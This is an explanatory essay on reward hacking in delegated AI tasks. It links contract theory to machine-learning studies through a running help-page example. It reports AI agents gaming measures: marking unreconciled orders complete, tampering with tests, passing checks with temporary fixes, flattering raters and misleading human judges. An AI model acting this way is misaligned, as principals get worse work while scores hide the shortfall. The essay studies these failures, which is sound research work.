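# Reward hacking in delegated tasks that are hard to verify, and what formal contracts can do about it

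## Delegation, verification and reward hacking: the basic ideas

Reward hacking occurs when an AI agent scores well on a measure of success in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It is a problem of delegation, in which a principal (a person, a firm or another AI system) gives a task to an agent. The principal rarely sees everything the agent does, and the two may have different goals. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) equates it with a standard difficulty in AI alignment, where the objective that designers write down is an incomplete version of what they want.

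*Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel prize awarded to the economists Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, describes how a manager whom shareholders cannot watch may act in ways that raise his own payoff but reduce the total payoff. This is called moral hazard, and the usual remedy is to tie the manager's pay to something measurable, such as profit or the share price. Any such measure is a proxy, a stand-in for what the principal wants. For an AI agent, the proxy may be a test result, a rating, or a score that a judge (a person or another model) assigns using a rubric, or list of criteria.

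Suppose a company asks an AI agent to rewrite its help pages so that customers find them clear, and to delete the pages that the new ones replace. Nobody at the company will read all the new pages closely, since it delegated the job largely to avoid that work. Instead, the company accepts the job if a program finds no broken links and a second AI model rates the pages clear. The agent can meet both conditions by doing the job well, but it can also meet them by removing most of the links and dropping the awkward exceptions from the refund page, which makes that page easier to read.

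### What counts as a hack

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designers want, with a proxy reward, which the agent learns to increase. When an agent follows a policy π, or rule for choosing actions, its expected true reward is J(π) and its expected proxy reward is J̃(π). The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which J̃(π′) > J̃(π) but J(π′) < J(π), meaning that a switch from π to π′ increases the expected proxy reward while reducing the expected true reward.

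Reward hacking is very hard to rule out altogether. Expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so when two reward functions differ, some change in behaviour will raise expected reward under one and lower it under the other. If every policy is open to the agent, including randomised ones, two genuinely different reward functions can be unhackable only when one of them is constant, and a constant proxy gives the agent nothing to optimise. This result concerns what is possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone does not determine whether the policy that training produces will do good or harm.

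*Correlated Proxies* (2024) comes closer to practice by adding a baseline of ordinary behaviour. Designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true goal under that behaviour, and an agent hacks the proxy when optimising it gives a worse true result than the baseline. In the paper's traffic example, the proxy is average speed and the baseline is typical human driving. The autonomous vehicles learn to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the road flows freely while cars on the ramps stand still. Average speed rises, but the true reward falls below the baseline. However, the baseline is a low standard. If the old refund pages are the baseline and the stripped-down page still serves customers slightly better, the definition does not count it as reward hacking.

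A stricter rule defines reward hacking by what the agent does. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts a coding agent as having hacked the tests if it tampers with them, even if its answer is correct, but not if it merely reads the test files. This rule suits a written policy, because policies forbid acts. A principal who cares only about the help pages will prefer to judge by outcomes.

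Hacks also differ in where the loophole lies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed scores from loosely constrained environments, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. If a judge gives high marks to a refund page that leaves out the exceptions, the score is flawed, and the company has to change what it rewards. If the link checker skips pages marked as drafts and the agent marks the difficult pages as drafts, the environment is too loosely constrained, and the company has a bug to fix.

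### Hacking, honest error and lack of skill

A high score on poor work does not prove that the agent gamed the score. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task to show how similar gaming and honest failure can look. The agent must reconcile orders with delivery records, and it sees a score equal to the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The tools deliberately allow the agent to strike an order off the list, or to mark one complete without reconciling it. In each of three scripted runs with six orders, the score is 100 per cent but real progress is 50 per cent. In one run, the agent works through all six orders but makes mistakes in three. In another, it reconciles three and marks all six complete. In the third, it reconciles three and strikes the others off the list.

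Kezendirane distinguishes reward hacking from honest mistakes by undoing the suspect step and recomputing the score. Clearing the unsupported ticks, or restoring the missing orders, lowers the score to 50 per cent. The run with honest mistakes has no such step, so its score stays at 100 per cent.

Honest failure can be more common than manipulation. In 60 unprompted runs, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempted manipulation 14 times, succeeded honestly 9 times and failed honestly 35 times. In 29 of those honest failures, the score exceeded the real progress, so if every such gap were treated as cheating, most of the runs flagged would be honest. Much of the trouble was lack of skill. In a separate test of ability, the same model completed 2 of 10 runs, while the more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 9. These agents are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the proportions may not carry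 over to stronger ones, but the difficulty of telling manipulation from honest failure does. Kezendirane's labels still cannot distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion. "Reward hacking" in this sense describes behaviour, regardless of intent.

The distinction matters to the principal because the right response depends on the cause of the failure. If the agent slipped, the principal can ask for another attempt, and if it lacked the skill, the principal can choose a different agent. If the agent hacked the measure, another attempt judged by the same measure may produce the same hack.

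### What makes a task hard to hand over

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design proposal from Google DeepMind, describes a task by eleven characteristics: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background the agent needs and how sensitive that background is) and subjectivity. Verifiability, subjectivity and reversibility are most directly relevant to reward hacking and the damage it can do.

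A task's verifiability depends on how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome. A principal can accept a mathematical proof from an agent it does not trust, because checking the proof is enough. Open-ended research is hard to verify, so the principal needs either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the principal keep splitting a task until each piece matches an available check, a rule they call contract-first decomposition.

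Subjectivity is the extent to which a task's success depends on preference rather than fact. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a request for a compelling logo, where a person has to supply the standard through repeated rounds of feedback. Whether a help page is clear is also subjective, because a novice and an expert may disagree about it without either being mistaken. Tomašev and colleagues expect disputes over such work even when the rubric is precise.

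But a task can be hard to verify without being subjective. Whether the instructions on each help page still match the product is a matter of fact, but finding out requires following every one of them. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, observe that people who delegate programming do not intend to review the result line by line. Verification can also be hard because the evidence takes time to appear. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes agents that deliberately substitute a temporary recovery for a durable fix in order to pass the checks. The two may look the same on the day of the check. The company with the help pages also has to wait, because the real evidence is how many customers still call the support desk in six months.

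Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo a task's effects. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry is reversible, but sending the email to a customer is not, and deleting the database may not be. Reversibility is separate from the other two characteristics, verifiability and subjectivity. Deleting the old help pages is about the easiest part of the job to verify, since an address either returns a page or it doesn't, and it involves no subjective judgment, yet it may be permanent. If nobody kept a copy, the refund exceptions can't be restored when a customer complains that they are missing. Tomašev and colleagues let a system reassign a failed task automatically when the task is reversible, and call for a halt or a human decision when it is irreversible and critical. There is separate theory on whether to take an irreversible step now or wait.

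### Two meanings of "verifiable"

Economists and machine-learning researchers mean different things by "verifiable". Dimitri (2018) explains in *A Characterization of Verifiability and Observability in Contracts* that, in contract theory, something is observable if the parties can see it and verifiable if a court can establish it. The company and the firm that supplies its agent may both read the new help pages and know that they are muddled. But if a court can't reliably establish this, a promise of "clear pages" is of little use in a lawsuit.

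Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, uses the example of a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door to illustrate the gap between observing and verifying. If the mine's costs were verifiable, the two could agree on a payment that depends on them. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole found a way to do this even when both sides can observe the costs but no court can verify them. The mine's manager announces a cost, and the plant may object that the true figure is lower. If it objects, the manager pays a large fine to a third party and then receives an offer to supply coal at a price halfway between the two figures. An honest manager would lose money at that price and refuses, and the plant then pays a fine too. A manager who accepts reveals that the announced cost was too high, and the plant receives the manager's fine. The manager therefore does best to announce the true cost.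 Hart knows of no real contract that works this way, but the argument is one reason to treat the "observable but not verifiable" assumption with care. Engert, in *Incomplete Contracts and the Courts*, describes it as the dominant but disputed view.

In machine learning, a reward is verifiable when a program decides it, rather than a human or another neural network, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). *UI-Mate* (2026), which builds training tasks for agents that operate computers, defines each task by a starting state E₀, a finished state E* and a checking program R that must satisfy R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1. *UI-Mate* separately tests whether R captures the instruction. This test is needed because a program that checks only whether the old help page is gone satisfies both equations, whatever the new page contains.

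A program can check work consistently and with little effort, and still be wrong about whether the task was done. Kezendirane's completion score was a simple fraction, and agents gamed it. The evidence from checks is also often one-sided. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that failing a check is evidence of an error, while passing shows only that the checks found none of the errors they cover. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that training still needs human judgements where a task is subjective or depends on context. Whether a court or a program does the checking, the practical question is how easily and reliably someone other than the agent can establish that the task was done.

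### Three senses of "contract"

The word "contract" causes similar confusion. Economists often use it to mean an incentive contract, a rule that ties pay or reward to observed results. Such a contract need not be legally enforceable, and Li and Kolotilin (2016), in *What is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize*, include informal agreements in the subject. Software engineers use the word for something closer to a specification, a statement of what must hold before, during and after the work that is precise enough for someone to check. Lawyers use it to mean an enforceable promise. Scott, in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, stresses that enforcement takes substantial resources and that courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did.

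The help-page job could involve all of these. A payment for every percentage point by which support calls fall is an incentive contract. "Every link works, and a backup exists before any deletion" is a specification. Signed terms that set out who bears the loss if the pages disappear are a legal agreement. Tomašev and colleagues combine these senses in their proposal for smart contracts, programs that hold the payment, pair each requirement with a way of verifying it and apply penalties automatically. The distinction is still useful because each can fail on its own. Even a flawless specification doesn't give anyone a reason to meet it, and a generous payment can be tied to the wrong measure. Nearly every real contract is also incomplete, meaning that it has no rule for some situations.

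### Who responds to the incentive

An incentive contract works only on someone who responds to incentives, as people do. In a study by Edward Lazear, cited by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, output per worker rose by 44 per cent after a car-glass company moved from fixed wages to piece rates. About half of the increase came from the average worker producing more, and the rest came from more productive workers joining or staying.

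Offering a language model money does very little to improve its work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table, and found that an offer of payment had no detectable effect on accuracy. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) had already found no meaningful overall effect from tips or threats on five older models. Because models may not want money, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first inferred from thousands of choices which outcomes each of seven models prefers. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a favoured outcome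 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When directly urged to do well, the models produced work that won 76.8 per cent of its comparisons, so they had room to improve and the judges could see the improvement.

Training shapes an AI agent by adjusting the model towards whatever earned reward. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the principal's problem as two nested loops. In the inner loop the agents adapt to the rewards, and in the outer loop the principal chooses those rewards for the behaviour they induce. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) makes the same distinction between an incentive that is part of the scoring and one that is only stated in a prompt.

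*How to Count AIs* (2026), on the legal liability of AI agents, accepts that training makes models respond to incentives, but argues that a competent agent will also respond to liability or the seizure of its assets if it knows about them and they affect its goals. The null results do not refute this, because an unpaid tip does not affect whether the agent can finish its task, whereas a frozen account might.

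The firm that supplies the agent does respond to money in the ordinary way. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest modelling the agent itself as if it maximised payment minus cost, and concede that this to some extent conflates the agent with its provider. Their evidence is about the provider. When users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained of worse results on complex work, its creator Boris Cherny pointed to two design changes: the model now decided how long to think, and its default effort was set to a middle level. Both save computation, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen read them as raising the provider's profit while making users worse off. Payment per token (the unit of text by which providers bill) rewards the provider for wordiness, while a flat subscription rewards it for doing work that costs it less. A company that pays by the token gives its supplier a reason to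 favour long help pages, but the agent will write them only if the supplier's training or settings lead it to.

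## Why effort moves to the qualities that are scored

The agent that drops the refund exceptions from the help pages has put its effort into what the link checker and the readability judge measure. It has not tampered with anything, and both checks work as intended. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, treats putting too little effort into unmeasured qualities as a separate mechanism from exploiting visible test cases or manipulating the environment, and warns against combining these mechanisms into one rate.

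The difference between exploits and neglect matters because a company can often patch an exploit. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, simple hardening of the environment cut reward hacking by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 87.7 per cent, without reducing task success. Neglect has no bug to fix because it results from scoring some qualities and not others. Economists modelled this problem long before anyone trained a language model.

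### Paying for one task among several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over tying teachers' pay to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. The opponents argued that a fixed salary would be better. Standard theory could not represent their argument because it gave the agent only one task.

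In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent divides effort among several tasks at a private cost C. The work produces a benefit B for the principal, who sees only noisy signals of it and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of signal. Suppose there are two tasks, teaching basic skills (1) and teaching higher-order thinking (2), and only basic skills produce a signal. If the teacher does some of both, the best rate of pay for test results is

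α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, and the double subscripts on C describe how effort on one task changes the marginal cost of effort on the same or the other task. The teacher's aversion to risk is r, and the noise in the test is σ². The denominator reflects the older result that incentives should be weaker when the test is noisy or the teacher is risk-averse. The new result is in the numerator, where C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of higher-order teaching that each additional unit of test preparation displaces. The principal has to subtract the value of that lost teaching before setting the rate. If the loss is large enough, the best rate is zero or even negative, however accurate the test. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the case for rewarding test results gets stronger.

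In a second, starker example, a homeowner wants a contractor to finish on time, which is easy to measure, and to pay attention to detail, which isn't. The contractor will work a certain number of hours for a fixed price and doesn't mind how they are divided between the two. Any bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed more profitable than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor spends no time on detail, and without it the job is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best linear contract pays a fixed price with no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

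Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, so they can reward speed without sacrificing it. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that homeowners' repeated design changes could also explain the difference. They also cite studies of electronics firms by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, in which the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff rather than independent representatives.

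The fixed price works only because the contractor will do a decent amount of work without a bonus. An agent that did nothing unless rewarded would take the money and neglect both speed and detail. This matters for AI agents because the equivalent of a fixed price is to train less hard on the score, or to leave a quality out of it, and both rely on what the model already does well.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when tasks can be separated, it is best to give the easily measured ones to one agent, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure ones to another, with weak incentives. The company could have one agent repair links and reward it strictly on the link checker's result, while another rewrites the refund page with no readability target. But the company can't assign a page's readability to one agent and its accuracy to another, just as a factory may be unable to separate the speed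 of a piece of work from its quality.

### A measure that is right on average

A contract can go wrong even when it covers a single task with an exact measure. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that contracts that pay for something other than the principal's objective generally fail to produce the best possible effort, even when the agent is indifferent to risk. How well such a contract works depends on how closely the measure and the objective respond to the same work.

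Suppose half the help pages concern refunds and half concern passwords. An hour on a refund page adds 2 units of value for customers but raises the clarity rating by only 1 point, because the exceptions are awkward to read. An hour on a password page adds 1 unit of value and raises the rating by 2 points. On average, an hour adds 1.5 units of value and 1.5 points, so the rating looks like an excellent proxy. If the burden on the agent of working h hours on a page is equivalent to h²/2 units of value, the ideal is 2 hours on each refund page and 1 hour on each password page.

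An agent paid per rating point does the reverse. The best single rate is 0.8 per point, and at that rate the agent spends 0.8 hours on each refund page and 1.6 on each password page. This yields 64 per cent of the greatest possible surplus. The rating contains no noise here and the agent bears no risk, so a more precise rating would not help. To do better, the company would need to know which pages are worth the work and pay accordingly. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this problem is formally the same as their own, since failing to distinguish situations has the same effect as failing to distinguish tasks.

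### From paid workers to trained agents

Since a trained model does not tire, its "effort" can instead stand for any limited resource that it could put to different uses, such as answer length, computing time, or the changes that a given amount of training can make.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider an agent that responds only to the score. The principal values several attributes of the world, the score includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. They first prove that if the optimisation settles anywhere, every attribute left out of the score settles at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could lower one slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the score. They note that this need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the condition for unlimited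 harm, which is roughly that the omitted attribute can fall far enough and that no feasible gain in the others can make up for an attribute that keeps falling.

In one example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its designers score only the first two. As the system optimises that score, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. Optimising an incomplete score can therefore help up to a point, but optimising further does harm.

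In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (March 2026), Wang and Huang build on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model with a less extreme one. They make five assumptions: quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, optimisation moves the agent towards the score, resources are limited, and tools interact to create new dimensions of quality. They need the last assumption only for a separate result about tools.

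The agent's behaviour depends on the alignment gap, a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the agent acts entirely on the principal's values, and at λ = 1 entirely on the score. If w is the weight the principal gives a quality and r is its weight in the score, the agent gives the quality an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w if it is scored and (1 − λ)w if it is not. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the qualities to maximise the weighted total, with diminishing returns to effort on each quality.

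Wang and Huang prove (Proposition 1) that every unscored quality receives no more effort than it would under the principal's ideal plan, and that the total value is lower. The proof uses the ratio of the agent's effective weight on each quality to the principal's weight. This ratio is 1 − λ for unscored qualities and higher for scored ones, because the score adds to the agent's weight. When the budget is fixed, only relative weights affect how the agent divides it, so the qualities with the lowest ratio cannot gain effort. If one of them did, all the others would have to gain as well, and the total would exceed the budget.

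### Two qualities and one score

Suppose the company values the readability and accuracy of its help pages equally, but the judge scores only readability, with a weight of 1. The output of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. The ideal plan spends 0.5 on each. Because output follows a square root, effort divides in proportion to the squares of the effective weights. At a gap of 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for readability and 0.5 for accuracy. Their squares are 1 and 0.25, so readability gets 0.8 of the effort and accuracy gets 0.2.

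| Alignment gap | Effort on readability | Effort on accuracy | Total value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 23% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 29% |

Total value falls only slightly at a gap of 0.5 because gains in readability offset most of the harm from lower accuracy, but better readability does little to help a customer who acts on a wrong refund page. Accuracy falls by 37 per cent at that gap and by 86 per cent at a gap of 0.9.

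The comparison is with the best the same agent could do, so a more capable agent can neglect accuracy and still deliver more of it than a weaker agent. With a budget of 4 instead of 1, the agent still splits its effort 80 to 20 at a gap of 0.5, but accuracy now receives 0.8 units, more than a perfectly aligned agent with a budget of 1 would give it. Wang and Huang conjecture that this reverses at some level of capability, where an agent starts to gain more from making its output hard to assess than from improving it, but they say they have not proved this.

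### Testing the distortion index

Wang and Huang define the distortion index as the ratio of a quality's effective weight to its true weight, and propose computing it before deployment to predict which qualities an agent will neglect. According to their Corollary 1, when all qualities have the same returns to effort, the agent puts too much effort into scored qualities with an index above 1 and too little into those with an index below 1.

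The second half of this rule is wrong. If the score's weight on readability in the example falls from 1 to 0.9 and the gap stays at 0.5, the index for readability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the rule predicts under-investment. But effort depends on how the two indices compare, and the index for accuracy is only 0.5. Readability therefore gets 0.9025/(0.9025 + 0.25), or about 0.78, of the effort, against an ideal of 0.5. The original case also contradicts the rule, because the index for readability is exactly 1 and the agent still puts 0.8 of its effort into it.

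Comparing the index with a fixed number is a mistake because the qualities compete for the same budget. The right threshold is the value of one more unit of budget under the agent's weights, divided by that unit's value under the ideal plan. In this example the threshold is about 0.76, and a quality gets too much effort when its index is above that. Finding the threshold requires solving the whole allocation problem, which makes the index much less appealing as a shortcut.

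By the corollary, a quality with a higher index also gets more effort than one with a lower index. This holds if the principal values all qualities equally, as the proof assumes, but it fails otherwise. If the principal values accuracy four times as much as readability, with the score weight at 1 and the gap at 0.5, the indices are again 1 for readability and 0.5 for accuracy, but accuracy gets 0.8 of the effort, still below its ideal share of 0.94. Proposition 1 holds in both counterexamples, because it requires only that the unscored quality get less effort than it should.

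In the example, better coverage and a smaller alignment gap are substitutes, meaning that each makes the other less valuable. Wang and Huang wrongly describe them as complements. Adding accuracy to the score with the correct weight removes the whole loss, which is 23 per cent of the ideal value at a gap of 0.9, 5 per cent at 0.5 and nothing at 0. Checking is therefore worth most when the agent is least trustworthy, which fits the intuition that a principal who can check everything easily has less need for trust.

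The procedure that Wang and Huang recommend includes steps for estimating the principal's weights and the score's weights, but not λ. Without λ, a company may be able to guess which qualities are at risk but can't tell whether it faces the 5 per cent loss or the 23 per cent one. It also has to list the qualities first, and it may leave out the refund exceptions.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, keeps the name "distortion index" for a simpler quantity, one minus the ratio of a quality's test coverage to that of the best-covered quality. If no test measures honesty, honesty scores 1, the worst value. The index is useful for checking which qualities the tests leave out, but it cannot predict how much effort will move to the tested ones because it omits the principal's weights and the alignment gap.

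### Does adding tools make it worse?

Wang and Huang's second proposition concerns agents that use tools, such as a browser, a database or an email account. Each tool adds a quality to get right, and each pair of tools may add another. An agent with a database and an email account could send private records to the wrong person, which it couldn't do with only one of them. If every pair adds one quality, T tools create T + T(T − 1)/2 qualities. Suppose the company can afford three checks per tool. With 5 tools it can check all 15 qualities, with 10 tools it can check 30 of 55, and with 50 tools it can check 150 of 1,275, or about 12 per cent. As tools are added, the share it can check tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

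The arithmetic is right, but it does not account for how much each quality matters. Many pairs of tools may never interact in a way the principal would notice. Falling coverage also does not imply rising harm, although Wang and Huang conclude that the severity of hacking grows without bound. The square-root example can be extended to the qualities just counted, with all of them valued equally and each scored quality given a weight of 1. At a gap of 0.5, the loss is zero with 5 tools, 4.8 per cent with 10 and 3.9 per cent with 50. At a gap of 0.9, it is 20 per cent with 10 tools and 42 per cent with 50, but about 17 per cent with 1,000. When nearly everything is unscored, the score affects only a small part of the work, and the agent divides the rest according to the weight it still gives to the principal's values.

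The pessimistic conclusion holds if the gap is 1, because nothing then supports the unscored qualities. It also holds if designers increase the weight on the remaining checks to keep the score's overall influence constant, in which case the loss at a gap of 0.5 is 9 per cent with 10 tools and 41 per cent with 50. The harm therefore depends on how much weight designers put on the remaining checks as well as on the number of tools.

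If one judge read the entire record of the agent's work and gave a single overall mark that included every quality with the right weight, the agent would choose the ideal plan. Wang and Huang argue that a single mark would make coverage even worse, because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. This does not follow from their model, in which the agent already maximises a single number, the weighted total. An overall mark fails when the judge overlooks things or gives them the wrong weight, for instance by rewarding flattery, and these errors do not depend on how many numbers the judge reports.

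Wang and Huang propose a test of giving the same model more tools and checking whether the unscored qualities deteriorate. The nearest measurement is in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where exploits become more common as chains of tasks get longer and tasks get harder. Some models that never exploited the standard tasks did so on harder versions. This doesn't test the prediction directly, because longer chains don't necessarily involve more tools, and a model can neglect unscored qualities without exploiting the task. The *reward-lens* library includes a multiplier for the number of tools, which reaches about 6.6 at ten tools, enough to push any starting distortion above roughly 0.15 to the maximum. The library labels this multiplier a heuristic, and it should not be treated as evidence.

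### What "inevitable" depends on

Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as a structural equilibrium under any training method, rather than a correctable bug. Their proof supports this only under conditions that a principal can sometimes change.

The result holds only if the alignment gap is above zero and the scoring is incomplete. The first condition is a fair assumption, since no one has shown a way to bring the gap to exactly zero for a general-purpose model, but the table shows how much the size of the gap matters. Because of the second condition, the result doesn't apply to a mathematical proof that a checker can verify in full.

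The effort budget also has to be too small to make every possible improvement. In the example it always is, because square roots keep rising, so the agent can always gain by moving effort from accuracy to readability. Real tasks can run out of improvements. If the company has forty refund exceptions and the agent can check all of them in a few seconds, it need not sacrifice any to make the pages readable. A larger budget cannot fix a direct conflict, as when deleting an exception makes the page easier to read. That harm does not come from scarce effort, and the model does not cover it.

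Beyond the three conditions, the claim that the agent's plan must differ from the ideal also assumes that every quality deserves some effort. If the ideal plan gives no effort to an unscored quality, the agent can neglect that quality without any loss to the principal. The distortion also shrinks when work on a scored quality improves an unscored one. For example, an agent that checks each instruction to fix its links may discover that the instruction is out of date.

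The model also assumes that the agent responds to a known, fixed set of scored qualities. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, examines what changes when the agent doesn't know what will be scored. In their model, a developer tunes an AI system for a benchmark, and the evaluator wants the system to do well on every task that matters to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves some of these out, there are always cases in which the developer's best choice falls short of the social optimum. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random, the developer does best by improving on every task that might be drawn, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. The shortfall is then limited by how far those beliefs differ from the tasks' importance to society.

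The same idea works in the help-page example. Suppose the company tosses a coin after each job to decide whether to score readability or accuracy. It still performs one check per job, but the expected score gives both qualities the same weight, so effort splits evenly and the loss is zero at any gap. Randomizing lets the company do fewer expensive checks, but it must still be able to measure accuracy when the coin calls for it.

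Truong and colleagues show that the guarantee from secrecy also weakens as repeated rounds reveal which tasks the evaluator tends to use. Drawing fewer tasks per round slows this disclosure but makes the scores noisier, since their variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number drawn. To restore the incentive, the evaluator has to keep finding new tasks that the old tests missed.

### What happens in trained models

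The clearest evidence that training moves quality in the predicted direction comes from answers scored against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. To separate gaps in the rubric from mistakes by the model applying it, they compared strong judges with and without the rubric. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. Training had improved completeness and other criteria that an answer meets by mentioning something, but factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality had declined. This happened even when the model scoring answers during training agreed with the reference judges on about 92 per cent of criteria.

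The results fit the theory well, but not exactly. Higher scores went with longer answers that made more claims, so the model was not dividing a fixed length among competing qualities. Some of the decline may come directly from the extra claims, since each one is another chance to be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe their evidence for the cause as correlational.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to isolating a cause. Rubrics usually add up points, so several easy details can make up for a missing critical warning. Models trained this way covered more of the material, but their answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's, as judged on physicians' criteria held back from training. In medicine and dialogue, changing how the points were combined was enough to change this result, even with every criterion worded the same. In science, the wording mattered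 as well. The paper proposes grouping the criteria into dimensions that an answer must satisfy together, which raised appropriateness without reducing coverage. A principal who can't add more checks may therefore still benefit from not letting success on one check make up for failure on another.

The gap between scored and unscored quality is larger in software, but its cause is less certain. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that supplied the tasks, counts a change as successful if it passes automated tests. The maintainers would have sent back many changes that passed, because of poor code quality, damage to other code or a failure of the core function. They also accepted only 68 per cent of 47 human-written changes on a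 second look, though the projects had already merged them all, and METR measured the AI results against that baseline. The study shows that the tests leave out much of what maintainers want, but showing that training on tests drew effort away from it would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

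## How agents come to satisfy the judge instead of the goal

When a test leaves out code quality or accuracy, the principal can try to write a better test, because there is a fact to measure. But if the company also wants its help pages to sound friendly, there is no such fact, because whether they do depends on how the reader reacts. Subjective tasks like this one create problems beyond agents shifting their effort towards the qualities that are scored.

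The standard exists only in someone's judgement, so the company can check a judge's marks only against other judgements. If one judge gives a page 8 out of 10 and a panel gives it 5, nobody can look up which score is right the way they could look up whether a refund takes 14 days.

The agent can also influence the judge. A reader may mark a page more kindly if it flatters them, whereas the text around a link has no effect on whether the link works. The best-known form of this influence is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in Anthropic's preference data that people tended to favour answers that matched their own beliefs. Optimising a model against those preferences sometimes made it agree with people at the expense of truth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew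 an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

If the company and its supplier disagree, an outsider can only add another opinion. A contract can name someone whose opinion is final, but that person may still be wrong.

Principals also often discover what they want by looking at attempts. The company may ask for friendly pages, read three of them and realise it dislikes jokes about refunds. This makes early feedback valuable, but it means the agent's drafts help to set the standard. If no draft includes the refund exceptions, the company may never notice it wanted them.

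### Where the proxy enters

The simplest way to train a model on a subjective task is to ask people which of two answers is better. The proxy here is the choice itself, which may come from a hurried rater who doesn't know the subject. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse: what the developers truly want, which experts without a time limit might establish; the ratings that people give under time pressure; and the cheaper automatic score that training uses. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

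That automatic score usually comes from a reward model, because training needs far more ratings than people can supply. A reward model gives each answer a number, and its developers adjust it until the difference between two numbers predicts which answer a rater would choose. This creates another gap, because the data show which answer a rater chose but not why. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the rated data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer, and training will then produce answers far longer than any that people rated.

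A general-purpose language model can replace both the raters and the reward model. The developer shows it the request and the answer, and asks it to score the answer from 1 to 10. This is convenient, but nobody has fitted the judge to this principal's preferences, and the answer can contain text that sways it. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to fool the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers.

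A rubric splits the mark into weighted criteria, which a person or a model writes for each request. If s is 1 for a criterion that the judge ticks and 0 for one that it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight, the reward is

R = Σ(w·s) / Σw

The principal can read the list, which is an advantage over a bare number. But the proxy can now differ from the goal in two ways, because the list may omit something important and the judge may tick a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. For example, the judge might tick "explains the refund exceptions" for a page that says "some exceptions apply".

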